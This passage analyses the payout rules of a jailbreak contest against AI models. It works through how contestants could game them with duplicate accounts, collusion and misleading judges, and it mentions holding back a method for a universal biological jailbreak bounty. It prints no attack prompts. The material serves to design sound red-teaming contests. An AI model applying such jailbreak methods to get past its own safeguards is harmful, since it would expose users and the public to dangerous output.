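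**Fixed prices.** The organiser puts unspent money towards the next contest, because dividing it among the contestants would turn the fixed prices back into a pool. If the next contest takes place within 12 months and pays more for a new method, earlier reporters get the difference from its budget. Leaderboards continue, but without prize money.

### Attacking the new rules

The first test is whether someone can earn more by opening a second account. Suppose Dana was the first to break each of 40 targets on easier models and the first of two people to report a new method. She earns $1,000 for the breaks and $1,200 for the method. If she repeats everything from another account, the breaks earn nothing more because someone has already been paid for each of them. The method now has three reports, so her first account gets $1,000 for it and her second gets $200, which leaves her total at $2,200.

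She can still profit by passing off a reworded attack as a new method. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 5% of such claims. If their mistakes are independent, both judges accept one claim in 400. Each claim is then worth $4 on average, and an account with ten claims is worth $40, which is probably less than the price of borrowing someone's identity. But if the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, the account is worth $400, and some people would lend their identity for that.

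The organiser has to check each person's identity before they make a claim. If it checked only winners, Dana could make 1,000 claims from 100 accounts and would need borrowed documents only for the two or three that succeeded.

Suppose Dana colludes with Ivo and Ruth. Swapping breaks no longer helps them, because each combination of target and model pays only once. Giving away a method doesn't help either. If a stranger has already reported the method, Dana earns $400 by reporting it alone, but if she shares it with Ivo and Ruth, the three of them earn only $300 in total.

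One kind of collusion still pays. If all three found the same method independently, together they earn $1,400 if they report separately and $1,600 if only Dana reports. If Dana would have reported first, she could pay Ivo and Ruth $250 each to keep quiet. Ivo and Ruth would then each be $50 better off, and Dana $100. They have to trust each other, since Ivo could take the $250 and then collect another $400 by reporting anyway. The organiser pays $200 more and doesn't learn that three people found the method.

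Hoarding during the contest gains nothing, because prices don't rise and other people may claim the first breaks. Saving a method for a larger prize elsewhere can still pay. Suppose Dana has a template like the one Zou and colleagues describe, and it would earn her the first break for 96 combinations on easier models. With the payment for a new method, she would receive $4,000. But entering it could spoil her chance at OpenAI's $50,000 bounty for a universal biological jailbreak. If OpenAI sponsors the contest, as it did in 2025, it will see her attack and may repair the weakness. Ignoring the delay, she should hold the method back if she thinks it gives her more than an 8% chance of winning that bounty.

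The promise to pay the difference also protects less than it seems to. The $300,000 contest came 18 months after the 2025 one, so a 12-month promise would have cost the organiser nothing and given nobody a reason to report earlier. A two-year promise would have covered the later contest, and the organiser would have owed up to $61,200 on the first 50 methods if the price of a new method had risen in proportion to the budget.

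### What honest contestants lose

The new rules are hardest on people who are competent and persistent but seldom first. In 2025, someone with 300 breaks would have earned at least $300 from the pools if all of them counted, and might also have won a leaderboard prize. Places 11 to 100 on the overall board paid $389 on average. Under the new rules, the same person earns nothing for a combination that someone else has already broken, and $1.56 for a method if they are the tenth person to report it.

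Rewarding first breaks also favours whoever is online when a wave opens. The organiser could release half of each week's targets 12 hours after the rest, so that contestants in different time zones each get a fair start on some of them.

Only 12 newcomers would receive money, instead of as many as 50. Honest finders would also lose some payments, because either judge can mistake a new method for a duplicate.

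The total payout could also be well below the advertised $170,000. If contestants find only 30 new methods, $32,000 goes unspent. If they find more than 60, the organiser has no money left to reward the others, even though each may be a real weakness.

The sponsors would also get much less data for comparing models, because contestants have little reason to attack a combination again once it has paid out. An organiser who mainly wants that comparison should keep the shared pools and add identity checks, though friends could still swap breaks. The organiser could at least drop the $100 prizes for new accounts, which are the easiest to abuse and make up only 3% of the money.
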